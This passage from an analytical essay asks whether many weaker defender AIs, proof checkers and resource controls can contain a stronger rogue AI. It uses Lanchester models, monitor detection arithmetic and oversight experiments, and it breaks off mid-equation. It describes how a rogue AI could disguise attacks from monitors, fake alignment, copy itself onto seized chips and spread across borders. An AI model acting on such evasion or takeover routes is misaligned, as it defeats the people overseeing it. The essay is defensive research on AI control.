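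Defenders have to judge many things that nobody can yet express in formal logic, such as whether an email is manipulative or a change to a power station's settings is harmful. These cases need human or AI judges, who can be fooled in ways that a proof checker can't.

### Software with no opening to find

Programmers can also prove things about software, and these proofs matter more for defence than proofs in number theory. An operating system's kernel (not the same as a proof checker's kernel) controls the computer's memory and decides what each program may do, so an attacker who takes it over usually controls the whole machine. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, have proved that its code does what its specification describes and nothing else. They have also proved that, in some configurations, a program running on seL4 cannot read or change another program's data without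 permission.

One common attack sends a program more data than it has set aside space for, so that the excess overwrites neighbouring memory, perhaps with the attacker's instructions. A tester can try a million inputs and miss the one that works, but the seL4 proof covers every possible input, so even a very clever attacker can't break the verified code this way. The developers didn't have to imagine the attack or match the attacker's skill at hacking.

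The seL4 kernel's developers say nobody has found a functional defect in its verified code since they completed the proof in 2009. That code runs to about 10,000 lines and has been in real products for more than a decade. Over the same period, the developers did find defects in unverified versions of the kernel and in the small unverified parts of verified versions. The comparison is fairly good because the same project produced both kinds of code, though the count is the developers' own. They also cite outside researchers who spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert, a compiler (a program that translates code into machine instructions) with a similar proof. As of early 2011, it was the only compiler they had tested in which their tool could find no wrongly translated code.

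An attacker can still exploit what the proof assumes or leaves out. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions. The hardware must work as its makers describe. About 1,200 lines of startup code and a few hundred lines of assembly code must be correct. Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor must be absent or well behaved. The proof that secrets don't leak also leaves out timing, so secret information might leak through how long an operation takes. The developers know about this hidden channel and can warn people.

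Whoever installs seL4 could also undo its protection by giving two programs access to each other's memory when they should be separate. A payment program with a mistake in its own rules can still send money to the wrong account, even if the kernel beneath it is sound. *The Proof*, by Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean".

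Almost all software still has no such proof, mainly because proofs used to take so much work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took around 20 years of human work and 500,000 lines. In 2026 Anthropic's AI produced 13 million lines in 11 days for Fermat's Last Theorem. AI tends to write longer proofs than necessary, so the line count exaggerates the progress, but proofs clearly take far less work than they used to.

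Proofs about software are becoming easier to produce too. De Moura's talk *Lean* (2026) describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote zlib, a widely used data-compression program, and proved the new version correct for every input. In a later talk, also called *Lean* (2026), de Moura said that the makers of the messaging app Signal and two partners had announced a project in April to verify the protocol and code that protect more than 100 million people's messages.

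Attackers can exploit flaws in the old software until people replace it. Ordinary hardening, which means fixing known weaknesses and restricting access, doesn't guarantee security, and in 2026 frontier models broke into a hardened test network. Drexler's plan would work best if people had already replaced the software that keeps them alive, but they have only begun to replace it.

### Pathogens

*My response to AI 2027* (2025), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gives the fullest comparison of several kinds of attack. It responds to a scenario in which an AI secretly infects almost everyone with engineered diseases and then triggers them. Buterin thinks such a clean victory is unlikely if people use the technology the scenario assumes. His numbers are rough estimates.

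Buterin guesses that cleaner air could cut the spread of an airborne disease by a factor of 4, telling people at once when they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, together they would cut spread by a factor of 18, and he gives a range of 10 to 20. An outbreak dies out when each case leads to fewer than one other on average. In a population without immunity, one measles case leads to roughly 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, but a tenfold cut would leave it above one. So these measures might stop measles, but with little margin against a more contagious disease.

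Air filters, ultraviolet lamps and well-fitting masks require almost no intelligence from the defender. A filter traps particles of a given size whatever genes they carry, so an AI can't defeat it by designing a different genome, though it could choose a disease that doesn't spread through the air. Vaccines require more intelligence because someone has to identify the pathogen, design a vaccine and manufacture it while people are falling ill. The defender has a sample to study by then, but a much slower designer might not have a vaccine ready in time.

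Buterin leaves out mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules), but expects a full biological war with an AI to be extremely dangerous even without it. He hopes that a high chance of partial failure would deter an AI that already held a powerful position. It might not deter a rogue AI that expected its operators to delete it anyway.

### Persuasion

To counter an AI that is superhumanly good at persuasion, Buterin proposes giving each person their own AI, "slightly less Wildly Superintelligent" than the persuader. LeCun's requirement for his voters' assistants was only slightly higher. Some of the work is simple, such as checking a web address or a known rumour against a list, which an app can do. Noticing that somebody is using a series of true statements to lead a person towards a disastrous decision is much harder, and probably takes an AI that understands people nearly as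 well as the persuader does.

Some defences against persuasion work without anyone judging the message. A laboratory can require three people in different cities to approve any release of a dangerous sample, and forbid them to discuss it with an AI. The rule works even if each of them could be talked into anything, as long as the AI can't reach them. Buterin suggests first protecting the politicians, officials and programmers whose decisions matter most, because protecting everyone would take too long. He also wants people to get their information from many separate sources. He cites small pilot projects, but no experiment that tests a personal AI against a stronger persuader, so his claim about a slight gap is a guess.

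### Chips and power

Drexler's idea of restricting an adversary's resources applies most directly to computer chips and electricity. Cutting off a data centre's power stops any AI running there, however capable. The hard part is choosing the right target before the AI copies itself elsewhere or persuades the operator not to cut the power.

These problems are easier to solve early. Buterin favours a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and points out that tools for checking the inside of chips would help both to enforce it and to secure computers against attack. Governments could set up such a system with today's AI, or with none. But it would become less effective if developers learned to run dangerous systems on fewer or older chips.

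Buterin also says that the countermeasures depend on each other. Air filters and sensors won't help if the rogue AI can hack every country's defences at once, controls the police, or has convinced people that they don't need protection. He concedes that defence is unrealistic when one actor gets very far ahead of everyone else. Filters work without intelligence, so Buterin rejects the premise that the barriers themselves must match the rogue AI's capability. But his argument still relies on the world's second-strongest AI to install filters everywhere by 2030.

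### Specialists against generalists

Con-leche fits LeCun's claim that a specialist with similar computing power beats a generalist. It only checks Lean proofs, and a far more intelligent general system has no obvious way to make it accept a false one. But the zlib case is evidence against the claim, because the AI that proved the program correct wasn't specially trained to prove theorems. General systems now do a lot of work that once needed a specialist, so the claim that specialists always beat generalists is too strong.

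A specialist also wins only if its opponent has to compete at the specialist's task. A program that guards a bank's network perfectly will not stop a rogue AI that bribes an employee. Con-leche is useful because every Lean proof has to pass through a checker, whatever method produced it. A specialised defender against a rogue AI would need a similar position, such as control of the electricity supply or of the machines that make DNA to order. LeCun's condition that the two AIs have similar computing power is also hard to meet, since the rogue might be running on most of a large company's chips.

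Under Drexler's post, one commenter doubted that people could find such narrow systems before somebody less careful built a general one. The commenter guessed that doing so would take a hundred times the resources spent on general AI. That looks too pessimistic now that a general AI can write a specialist program for people to check. Breitner explained his first idea for a new kind of proof checker to Claude on 30 July 2026, and eleven weeks later Lean was shipping the resulting checker, con-leche. But Breitner had an exact definition of what the program should accept and reject, and nobody has such a definition for the actions of a rogue AI.

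## How far can numbers and resources make up for lower capability?

A rogue AI might run on hacked servers, where it may not have to pass a proof checker or get anyone's permission to use electricity. It might also hide copies of itself and pay people to help it. Defender AIs that are individually worse at hacking and planning could still beat it if there were enough of them and their owners controlled most of the world's computers, money and factories.

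### Relative power

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, Barak argues that containment depends on relative power. The rest of the world can contain North Korea, which ranks 178th in output per person, and he expects defenders to contain AI attackers too, as long as the defenders' total intelligence, measured roughly in computing power, dominates the attackers'. In the comments, he explained that he adds up the intelligence each group of people controls rather than thinking of superintelligent AIs as individual units. By "dominates" he means a gap like the one between the United States and North Korea, which is far wider than the one between the United States and Russia.

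North Korea's scientists are presumably as intelligent as anyone else's, though. The country is poor and its opponents are rich, so the example shows what resources do when both sides have similar skill, not whether resources can make up for a lack of skill. Barak assumes they can in his choice of unit, because if intelligence is simply proportional to computing power, a thousand weak systems on a thousand chips are equal to one brilliant system on the same chips.

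Barak also expects the effort an attack takes to grow faster than the damage it does. He writes that killing a thousand people in one terrorist attack is much harder than killing as many in a series of small ones, and guesses that killing 99% of humanity would take at least ten times the effort of killing 90%. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments that he doubted both claims. He said terrorists may avoid very large attacks because the extra deaths don't serve their aims, and that killing 99% would take closer to twice the effort of killing 90%. He added that a rogue AI could win without killing everyone. If it starts with 0.1% of the world's resources and destroys 99.95% of its adversaries, it ends up with about twice as much as the survivors.

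Attackers may not be short of intelligence. Barak lists Pearl Harbor, 9/11 and the attack on Israel of 7 October 2023 as cases where more intelligence would often have helped the defender most. These cases also show a limit to his argument. In 2001 the United States had far more money, soldiers and analysts than al-Qaeda, and the attack still succeeded. Its resources let it recover and strike back afterwards. That ability protects well against an enemy whose first attack leaves most of those resources intact, but poorly against a disease that kills most people in a month.

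Commenters questioned whether defenders would have the larger share. One expected the most powerful AIs at any given time to be misaligned, because developers who are careful about alignment move more slowly and accept some loss of performance. Barak answered that AI has to be well aligned to be useful, so companies have a commercial reason to spend more on alignment. The reply was that an AI pretending to be aligned would also be very useful, until it was too late. The defenders' advantage is fragile if some of them may be pretending. If defenders hold 90 units of computing power against the rogue's 10, and a third of the defenders turn out to be on the rogue's side, the balance becomes 60 against 40. If all the defenders are copies of one model, they could change sides together.

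### A battle between copies

During the First World War, the British engineer Frederick Lanchester wrote simple equations for how two armies wear each other down, which military theorists use to work out how far greater numbers can make up for less skill. Applied to AI, the equations are only an illustration, since nobody has measured how many copies of one AI another can disable in an hour, but they show which factors determine whether greater numbers are enough.

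Let X be the number of defender copies and Y the number of rogue copies. Each defender disables x rogue copies an hour, and each rogue copy disables y defenders an hour. If every copy can always reach an opponent, the numbers change at these rates:

dX/dt = −yY and dY/dt = −xX

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives Lanchester's square law:

xX² − yY² = constant

Only the defenders can win if the constant is positive, and only the rogue can win if it is negative. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, calls xX² and yY² the two sides' fighting strengths. A side's strength grows with the square of its numbers but only in proportion to its effectiveness, because extra copies do more damage and also spread the damage their side takes.

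Suppose each rogue copy is 16 times as effective as a defender. X defenders beat Y rogue copies if X² is more than 16Y², so they need more than 4 times the numbers. Against 100 rogue copies, 400 defenders would destroy the copies but also be destroyed themselves. With 500, the defenders would win and have √(500² − 16 × 100²) = 300 left.

The result changes if the copies fight one against one, or if each side searches blindly for the other. In a blind search, losses depend on how many searchers there are and on how many targets there are to find:

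dX/dt = −yXY and dY/dt = −xXY

This leads to the linear law:

xX − yY = constant

Under the linear law, defenders need more than 16 times the rogue AI's numbers. The 500 defenders that won under the square law would disable only about 31 of the 100 rogue copies before they were all disabled themselves. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) likewise states that a modest increase in numbers can make up for poor fighting skill under the square law, but not under the linear one.

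*Modeling Warfare in Social Animals* describes two kinds of battle. In one, members of the larger group wait at the side until an opponent is free, and individual ability may decide the outcome. In the other, they gang up on isolated opponents, and numbers can matter far more. AI defenders might gang up by having one copy block a rogue's network connection while a second revokes its passwords and a third freezes its bank account. But if each rogue copy is on a separate machine that only one defender can enter at a time, the defenders have to fight one-on-one, as in the first kind of battle.

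Defenders can outnumber a rogue AI because weaker models usually take less computing power to run. Suppose both sides have the same amount of computing power, and one rogue copy uses as much of it as 8 defenders. The defenders then have eight times the numbers, which is twice what the square law requires and half what the linear law requires. If a rogue copy instead uses as much as 16 defenders, computing power rises in proportion to effectiveness. The weaker copies would then win easily under the square law. Under the linear law the two sides would tie, so whoever had more computing power would win, as Barak's accounting implies. His accounting therefore amounts to assuming that computing power rises in proportion to effectiveness and that the fight follows the linear law.

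Defenders keep a lead in numbers only while they control the chips, because the rogue AI can copy itself too. To make more copies, it needs only more chips and the file of numbers that defines the model, not months of training. If it takes over a data centre and grows from 100 copies to 200, the defenders need more than 800 copies under the square law, or more than 3,200 under the linear law, and they may have lost the computers they needed to run them.

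A defending force can mix weak and strong AIs. MacKay shows that a mixed force is as strong as one of the same size in which every unit has the average effectiveness. If 20 defenders, each as effective as a rogue copy, join 300 weak ones, the average effectiveness is about 1.94 and the force's strength is 1.94 × 320², or roughly 198,000. The 100 rogue copies have a strength of 160,000, so the mixed force wins, though neither group of defenders would have won alone. A few highly capable defenders could therefore make a large difference, but somebody would have to align them.

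### Getting the numbers into the fight

Dividing a large force wastes much of its strength. If the 500 defenders fight in five successive groups of 100, they have a fifth of the fighting strength they would have if they all fought at once, and the rogue wins with about 83 of its 100 copies left. Companies would be fighting this way if each waited for the rogue to reach its own network.

A large force can also be too big for the space it fights in. For example, ten thousand defender AIs can't all do useful work on one server. MacKay considers a small, very effective army facing a huge one. The small army has targets everywhere, while most of the huge army can't use its weapons. The early stages of the battle may then roughly follow the linear law, even though everyone can aim.

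Larger groups also need more effort to coordinate. *Coordination costs may counteract the positive effects of a larger group size* reviews studies of fights between groups of animals and finds that the larger group usually wins. Vervet monkeys are an exception. Their larger groups spread out more, and more spread-out groups were less likely to win. In the paper's mathematical model, coordination costs can cancel the advantage of numbers. AI copies can exchange messages far faster than monkeys can, but rival companies and governments may not allow messages between their systems.

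Lanchester's equations also fit real battles poorly. MacKay thinks this is unsurprising, because well-documented battles tend to be series of small, separate engagements. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) attributes the difference between simulated and real battles to chance events. Researchers who fit a more general equation have found very different parameter values for different battles. MacKay quotes one analysis of a range of battles in which strength grows with numbers to the power of only 0.7. At that rate, defenders would need about 50 times the numbers to offset a 16-fold disadvantage in effectiveness. So the figures of 4 and 16 are no guide to how many defenders to build. For AI too, the numbers needed to make up for lower capability depend heavily on whether many defenders can act against the same opponent at once.

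### Sum, weakest link and best shot

Most defensive work involves jobs like repairing software, watching for suspicious behaviour and guarding laboratories, rather than fighting battles. Adding defenders helps much more with some of these jobs than with others. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, set out three ways people's separate efforts can combine into something they all share. The result depends on the total of all contributions under the sum rule, only the smallest under the weakest-link rule, and only the largest under the best-shot rule.

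The economist Hal Varian applied these rules to computer security in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, using the example of a city behind a wall. If the wall's strength depends on the total work put into it, the builders' efforts add up. If attackers will climb over at the lowest point, the city's safety depends on the builder who does the least work. If the city has several walls, one inside another, only the highest wall matters.

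Weaker defenders do well under the sum rule, as long as each can do a share of the work. If one expert system can check 1,000 programs a day for known flaws and a cheaper one can check 50, 20 of the cheaper ones do the same job.

Detection usually follows the best-shot rule, since one correct alarm is enough. Suppose ten monitors watch a rogue AI, and each catches an attack 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, all ten miss an attack with probability 0.7^10, or about 3%, so together they catch about 97% of attacks. If they all miss the same attacks, the ten together catch only 30%, the same as one monitor.

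Real monitors would fall somewhere in between, and how much adding more of them helps depends on why they fail. Suppose the rogue can hide half its attacks from every monitor, and each monitor catches 60% of the rest. Each monitor still catches 30% of all attacks. Ten together catch almost every undisguised attack but none of the disguised ones, or about 50% of the total. A thousand would also catch about 50%. Only experiments can settle how much the errors of actual AI models overlap.

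Ten monitors also raise more false alarms than one. If each wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, independently of the others, about 9.6% of harmless actions will get at least one flag. On 100,000 harmless actions a day, that means about 9,600 false alarms instead of 1,000. Barak argues that people can set a low threshold for flagging, because a flag doesn't block the user's work and only requires someone to investigate. That is true when the investigation can wait until the next day. But when a rogue AI could finish its attack within minutes, someone has to halt the action before investigating it, so each false alarm interrupts harmless work.

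Defence follows the weakest-link rule when losing any one target would be a disaster. Suppose ten laboratories each store a dangerous pathogen, and each has a 95% chance of keeping a rogue AI out. If the chances are independent, the probability that all ten keep it out is 0.95^10, or about 60%. In *Asymmetric Conflict*, Clark and Konrad (2007) modelled a defender that must hold every front against an attacker that needs to win only one. In their model, a defender with enough fronts to hold gains nothing from the contest, even if it has an advantage on each front, and it sometimes does best to surrender without a fight.

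Numbers can help here too, if the extra defenders back each other up. If each laboratory has a second guard, also 95% reliable, the attacker gets in only when both fail. With independent failures, each laboratory is then 99.75% secure, and all ten hold about 98% of the time. But if the second guard is a copy of the first and falls for the same trick, the chance that all ten hold stays at 60%. Each additional laboratory lowers that chance, so the defenders might do better to close seven of the ten, which would raise the chance that the other three all hold to 86% without any new guards.

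These calculations assume that owners are willing to pay for defence. Varian finds that under the sum rule, whoever gets the most benefit for the cost does all the work, and everyone else relies on them. Hirshleifer finds that people underprovide a shared good even more when the best shot counts, because each can hope that somebody else will succeed, and much less when the weakest link counts, because nobody can leave the job to others. A company might therefore protect its own servers but contribute nothing to a monitoring system that protects the whole internet. Barak wants a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to go to safety research, monitoring and countermeasures at all times. A rule like this would be needed to turn the world's total capacity into defensive capacity, because most of it belongs to people with other uses for it.

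Varian also adds an attacker to his model. Each side weighs the cost of its effort against the value of winning. If the defender's cost is lower relative to that value than the attacker's, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to keep it away. If the attacker's relative cost is lower, the defender has to make its maximum effort. Cheap, weak copies lower the defender's costs, so they could be enough to deter a thief who will move on to an easier target. They probably wouldn't deter a rogue AI that expected its operators to delete it anyway.

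### What no number of weaker minds can do

All of these models give the weak defender some chance of success. If that chance is zero, multiplying it by a million doesn't help.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes three ways for a system to be far more intelligent than people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence* defines the collective kind as many smaller intellects whose combined performance vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system across many very general fields. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* defines the quality kind as a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* explains that a collective superintelligence is especially good at tasks that can be split into parts and done at the same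 time. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot do at all, just as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

Pooling weak defenders creates something like a collective intelligence, but the rogue may think better than any of them in ways that numbers can't make up for. Suppose a letter written in Hungarian contains a threat. A thousand people who know no Hungarian could count the words and compare the handwriting, but they couldn't find the threat by voting, whereas one Hungarian speaker would see it at once.

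Many weaker AIs can solve some problems together even if each has only a small chance of success. Suppose a defender trying to design a vaccine succeeds once in a thousand independent attempts. After 5,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is 99.3%. This helps only if somebody can recognise the good design, perhaps by testing it in a laboratory. Otherwise the defenders won't know which of the 5,000 candidates to use. Proof checkers are valuable partly because they can reliably find a correct proof among many bad attempts. No such test exists for whether a rogue AI's proposal is a trap.

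Numbers help less when defenders must react quickly. The reading-group guide compares a person who thinks ten times as fast with ten people working in parallel. The fast thinker finds a fact on the internet ten times as quickly, while the ten people find it only a bit more quickly than one person would. The guide also gives the example of a thief stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react only as fast as any other person, and the company adds no further thought at that moment. The company used its greater intelligence earlier, over months or years, to train staff and arrange the shop. A large pool of weak defenders would similarly be most useful before an attack, when it can write procedures, close security gaps and rehearse.

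In comments on the guide, readers argued over how much extra minds add even when there is plenty of time. One reader measured scientific output using four lists of significant advances, and found that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He guessed that the number of scientists rose by about as much, so total output hardly changed. He thought this was because the scientific community cannot absorb most of what its members produce. Others thought that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. A reader who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had to be far more complicated than the one before. He also doubted that science could keep up its present pace with as few people as it had in the 1700s.

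If organisation is the bottleneck, a million weak AI researchers might achieve little more than a thousand until somebody finds a better way to sort their results. If problems are getting harder, extra researchers still help, but each adds less than the last. Neither explanation gives reason to expect that doubling the number of defenders will double what they discover.

Bostrom distinguishes what a system can do directly from what it can do indirectly, by first building something better. The thousand people could learn Hungarian or pay for a translator. Similarly, a large group of limited minds could in time build a quality superintelligence, so he thinks the different kinds of superintelligence have the same indirect reach. For AI defence this route is slow, and it may raise the original objection again, because the more capable system would itself need aligning. It avoids that objection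 only when the weaker minds can build a tool they can check, such as a verified program.

### Which defensive jobs reward numbers

Each of a defender AI's four jobs (preparing, detecting, containing and defeating) includes several kinds of task, so it is more useful to group the tasks by kind than by job.

| Task | How efforts combine | What extra weak defenders add |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing known flaws in thousands of systems | Sum | Speed, if each can do the repair |
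| Watching for harmful actions | Best shot | Much better detection if they miss different attacks, and mainly false alarms if they miss the same ones |
| Guarding every dangerous laboratory | Weakest link | Back-up at each site, if one trick can't fool both guards |
| Shutting down every data centre the rogue is using | Weakest link | The ability to act everywhere at once, after somebody has identified the sites |
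| Finding a vaccine or a software fix during an attack | Best shot | More attempts, which help if each has some chance and a test can identify success |
| Removing the last hidden copy | Weakest link | More machines searched, which is no help if the defenders can't recognise a copy |
| Judging a plan that only the rogue understands | Best shot, with almost no chance for any one defender | Very little |

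Defenders have some control over which kind of task they face. A company that lets an AI agent propose any change to a power station needs a judge who understands every proposal. If the company instead permits only a short list of settings that engineers have already tested, the work becomes mostly checking and testing, which many limited systems can share. However, the agent can then no longer make useful changes that nobody thought of beforehand.

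### Surviving every new technology

The main objection to Barak's claim that humanity can survive an unaligned superintelligence also relies on weakest-link reasoning. A commenter under *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* expected superintelligent AIs to produce about a century of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal technologies. Aligned AIs would have to find a defence against each in time, and the commenter thought they would fail at least once. If defenders have a 90% chance of coping with each of ten such technologies, and the outcomes are independent, they have about a 35% chance of coping with all ten.

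In his post, Barak rejected Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, the idea that at some level of technology civilisation will by default be devastated. He argued that if aligned AIs dominated unaligned ones, they would discover each dangerous technology first, giving people time to prepare. He added that the COVID-19 pandemic showed how quickly governments can impose harsh measures. In the comments, he accused his critic of assuming that attack has an infinite advantage over defence. He thought 5,000 biology experts trying to foresee and prepare for an attack would have a good chance against 50 trying to do as much damage as possible.

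The commenter answered that the advantage doesn't have to be infinite. Asteroid defence is possible in principle, but if an asteroid had been heading for Earth 200 years ago, nobody could have built a defence within a few years. Greenblatt questioned Barak's numbers, using the example of mirror bacteria. He thought that if 50 experts could build them, it could plausibly take more than 5,000 to keep over 30% of people from dying, so the attacker's advantage could be well over 100 to 1. Another participant believed that mirror bacteria would be too hard to make and that people could eventually counter them. Barak replied that he was no biology expert and wasn't sure that intelligence was the limiting factor for either side.

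The critics are right that knowing an attacker's advantage is finite gives defenders little comfort unless somebody can show that it is smaller than their lead in resources, and for some technologies nobody knows how large it is. But their argument is weaker where it treats every technology as a separate gamble. Keeping a rogue AI away from chips, money and laboratories would help against all ten technologies at once, so the chance of surviving all ten could be well above 35%. Greenblatt himself acknowledged that American intelligence agencies might find it easy to stop a mirror-bacteria project if they tried. He also thought people could potentially win a war against a rogue AI substantially more capable than they are, though that would depend heavily on which AIs they could use, since their own might be misaligned.

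Numbers help most with that kind of early prevention. Many limited systems can share the work of watching thousands of laboratories and suppliers. But saving the world's crops from an organism nobody has seen before may take a discovery that none of them can make.

### Defenders have to obey the law

A defender AI's resources help only if it is allowed to use them. The people who run it are liable for what it does, so it has to work within the law. A rogue AI can spread through hacked servers, drain bank accounts, and manipulate or blackmail people into helping. The original account of the single domain theorem treats this as a basic asymmetry between the two sides.

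A defender's authority depends on who runs it. A private security company can protect its clients' computers but has few rights over anybody else's. Police can generally act only after someone has broken a law, and only in their own country. An army or intelligence service can act abroad, at the risk of starting a war. If the rogue's owner wants it stopped, defenders have permission to intervene. If the owner thinks it is harmless, perhaps only the police can act, and they may have to wait for a crime, which a rogue AI that gained power through lawful business and persuasion might never commit.

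In Lanchester's terms, legal limits can divide the larger force. A rogue AI crosses borders freely, so it may face one country's defenders at a time while the others wait for permission to act. It could also keep most of a company's defenders out of the fight by moving to a server the company doesn't own.

But lawful defenders also have advantages that a rogue AI would struggle to get. They can raise money openly, hire experts, warn the public and be believed, and ask the authorities to seize equipment or cut off a building's electricity. A rogue AI with stolen money has to hide the source, and anyone it hires may go to the police. The defenders' advantages are probably more useful for containment than the freedom to break into computers, because someone has to reach the right buildings. That freedom is more useful in an afternoon-long chase through servers in thirty countries, because court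 orders take longer than an afternoon.

Governments could reduce this handicap by agreeing in advance that certain defenders may enter infected machines in each other's countries. These powers would be dangerous if a defender were misaligned or its owners abused them, and a public that doesn't take rogue AI seriously has little reason to grant them.

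## What do experiments show about weaker AIs facing stronger ones?

In 1999 Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, played one game over the internet against more than 50,000 people from over 75 countries. His opponents voted on each of their moves, with advice from a few strong young players. Voting made the group play much better than its average member, but Kasparov still won, after 62 moves and four months. He later wrote that he had never put as much effort into any other game.

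Researchers can now run contests like this many times with AI models. Some experiments test whether a group of weak models can do the work of a strong one, and others how often a weak model catches a stronger one that is trying to evade it.

### Teams of agents

Whether a team outperforms a single agent depends mostly on how well the task can be divided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single AI agents with small teams across 260 combinations of model, team structure and benchmark, giving each team the same total computing budget as the single agent.

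On financial analysis, single agents scored 34.9% on average and teams with a coordinator scored 63.1%. One team member could read news about regulation while another searched company filings and a third looked at effects on operations, and the coordinator then combined their findings. On planning tasks in the video game Minecraft, single agents scored 56.8%, and the four kinds of team scored between 17.0% and 34.6%. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted it. A team split these steps among different agents, including one that checked an inventory everybody could already see. Each step depended on the one before, so the agents gained nothing by working at the same time, and their messages took computing power that a single agent would have used on the task.

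Across all six benchmarks, the teams' gains and losses nearly cancelled out, leaving them 0.3% worse than single agents on average. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent once that agent could do about 45% of the tasks alone. That threshold is a rough guide, because the statistical model behind it explained about 37% of the variation in results.

Some defensive work, such as reading the logs of a hundred machines at once to investigate a break-in, resembles the financial analysis. Chasing a rogue AI through a network is probably more like the Minecraft tasks, because each move depends on what the last one revealed.

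On a web-browsing benchmark, Kim and colleagues also tested 13 teams that mixed models of different strengths or from different companies. Mixed teams with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower than teams made up only of the stronger model. Mixed teams without one scored 2 points higher, mostly because of their strongest member. These results don't show whether a few strong defenders would help a large weak force, because the study compared mixed teams with all-strong teams, not all-weak ones.

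Other studies suggest that when teams do win, it is often because they use more computing power. *PACE* (2026) re-examines 318 comparisons from five earlier studies. In 53 of them, a team beat a single answer from one model but did no better than a baseline that sampled several answers without any communication. *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) finds that teams do no better than single agents when both use the same model and make the same number of calls to it. Organising weak models into a team therefore adds little by itself on many tasks, though defenders who control most of the world's chips can supply the extra computing power.

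### Many tries and a reliable checker

The simplest way to use extra computing power is to let a weak model try many times and keep its best attempt. Elo ratings, which come from chess, give a rough measure of how much this helps. Each 400-point difference multiplies the stronger player's odds of winning by ten, so a player who is 400 points behind wins about one game in eleven.

If a model makes eleven independent attempts at a task, the best one is ten times as likely to be among the first ten as to be the last. The best of ten attempts therefore beats a single attempt with odds of ten to one, which is a 400-point Elo advantage. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses this as a yardstick, since independent attempts gain exactly 400 points for every tenfold increase in computing power, whatever the task. If scores varied in the way Elo ratings assume, a weak model could make up a 400-point gap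 with ten attempts and an 800-point gap with a hundred.

Real scores can be less generous. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, ran about 100 copies of a small model, Qwen3.8-27B, for 12 hours each on 12 difficult tasks, with a program that scored every attempt. The first 20 copies achieved between 60% and 94% of the improvement that all 100 did. The researchers explain this with a bell curve. If attempts have an average score μ and a standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is

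μ + σa_N

where a_N is about 1.5 for 10 attempts, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. With an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the best of 10 attempts would score about 65, the best of 100 about 75 and the best of 1,000 about 82. Each tenfold increase in attempts adds less than the one before. A model that performs almost the same way every time gains hardly anything from repetition.

Wang and colleagues got better results from the same 100 copies by dividing them into ten teams of ten. Members of a team shared notes on a forum, the teams worked separately, and the scoring program kept the best result. On one task, writing a formal proof of a hard theorem, the best of 100 separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100 and the best of ten teams scored 54.8. Averaged over the 12 tasks, the teams' best result was 27% higher than the separate agents' best. A single team of 100 did worse than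 ten teams of ten on all four tasks where the researchers tried it. Large groups tend to settle on one approach, whereas separate teams keep exploring different ones.

For the same money, these teams beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol, a far stronger model, on four of eight tasks. This is the best direct evidence that weak systems can match a stronger one by working together. One of the 12 tasks was to develop an attack on a web browser, which defenders might do to find flaws in their own software. On its 16-step scale, individual agents using the small model averaged 3.75 and teams of ten averaged 5.40, still far from completing the attack.

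All of these tasks had an automatic scorer that agents could consult as they worked. Some defensive jobs have one too, such as repairing a program that must pass a fixed set of tests or writing a proof for a proof checker.

### Pooling without a checker

When nobody can tell which answer is right, a group has to choose one by voting or discussion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how many correct answers a vote can lose. At least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%. The best single model got 90.5%, so anyone who knew which model that was would have done better to use it alone. When models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

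Discussion recovers some of the lost knowledge. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (2026) tested groups of four models on the text questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The members averaged 17.6% on their own, and the groups scored 28% and 36% under two arrangements. At least one member had the right answer on 47.5% of the questions. Across all five of the paper's benchmarks, groups did better than their average member but worse than they would have done by always following a member who was right.

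Voting can still help when the voters are weak and different from each other. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports that the combined votes of several different small models substantially beat the best single one. Three rounds of debate between the models generally did no better than using the same budget for more votes.

No voting rule can find an answer that none of the voters gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, uses β for the share of questions that every model gets wrong. A system that picks one of the models' answers can't score above 1 − β. On a set of graduate-level science questions, β was close to zero when the models chose from a list of options, and clearly above zero when they had to write their own answers. With a short list, one of many models will often pick the right option by luck, but a defender trying to work out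 what a rogue AI is planning has no list to choose from.

### Oversight as the capability gap grows

In the experiments on pooling, nobody was trying to mislead the weak models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured what happens when somebody is. They had AI models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an attacker that is usually more capable. Each model received one Elo rating for playing guard and another for playing attacker. If those ratings are E_G and E_A, the guard's chance of winning is

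1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_G)/400))

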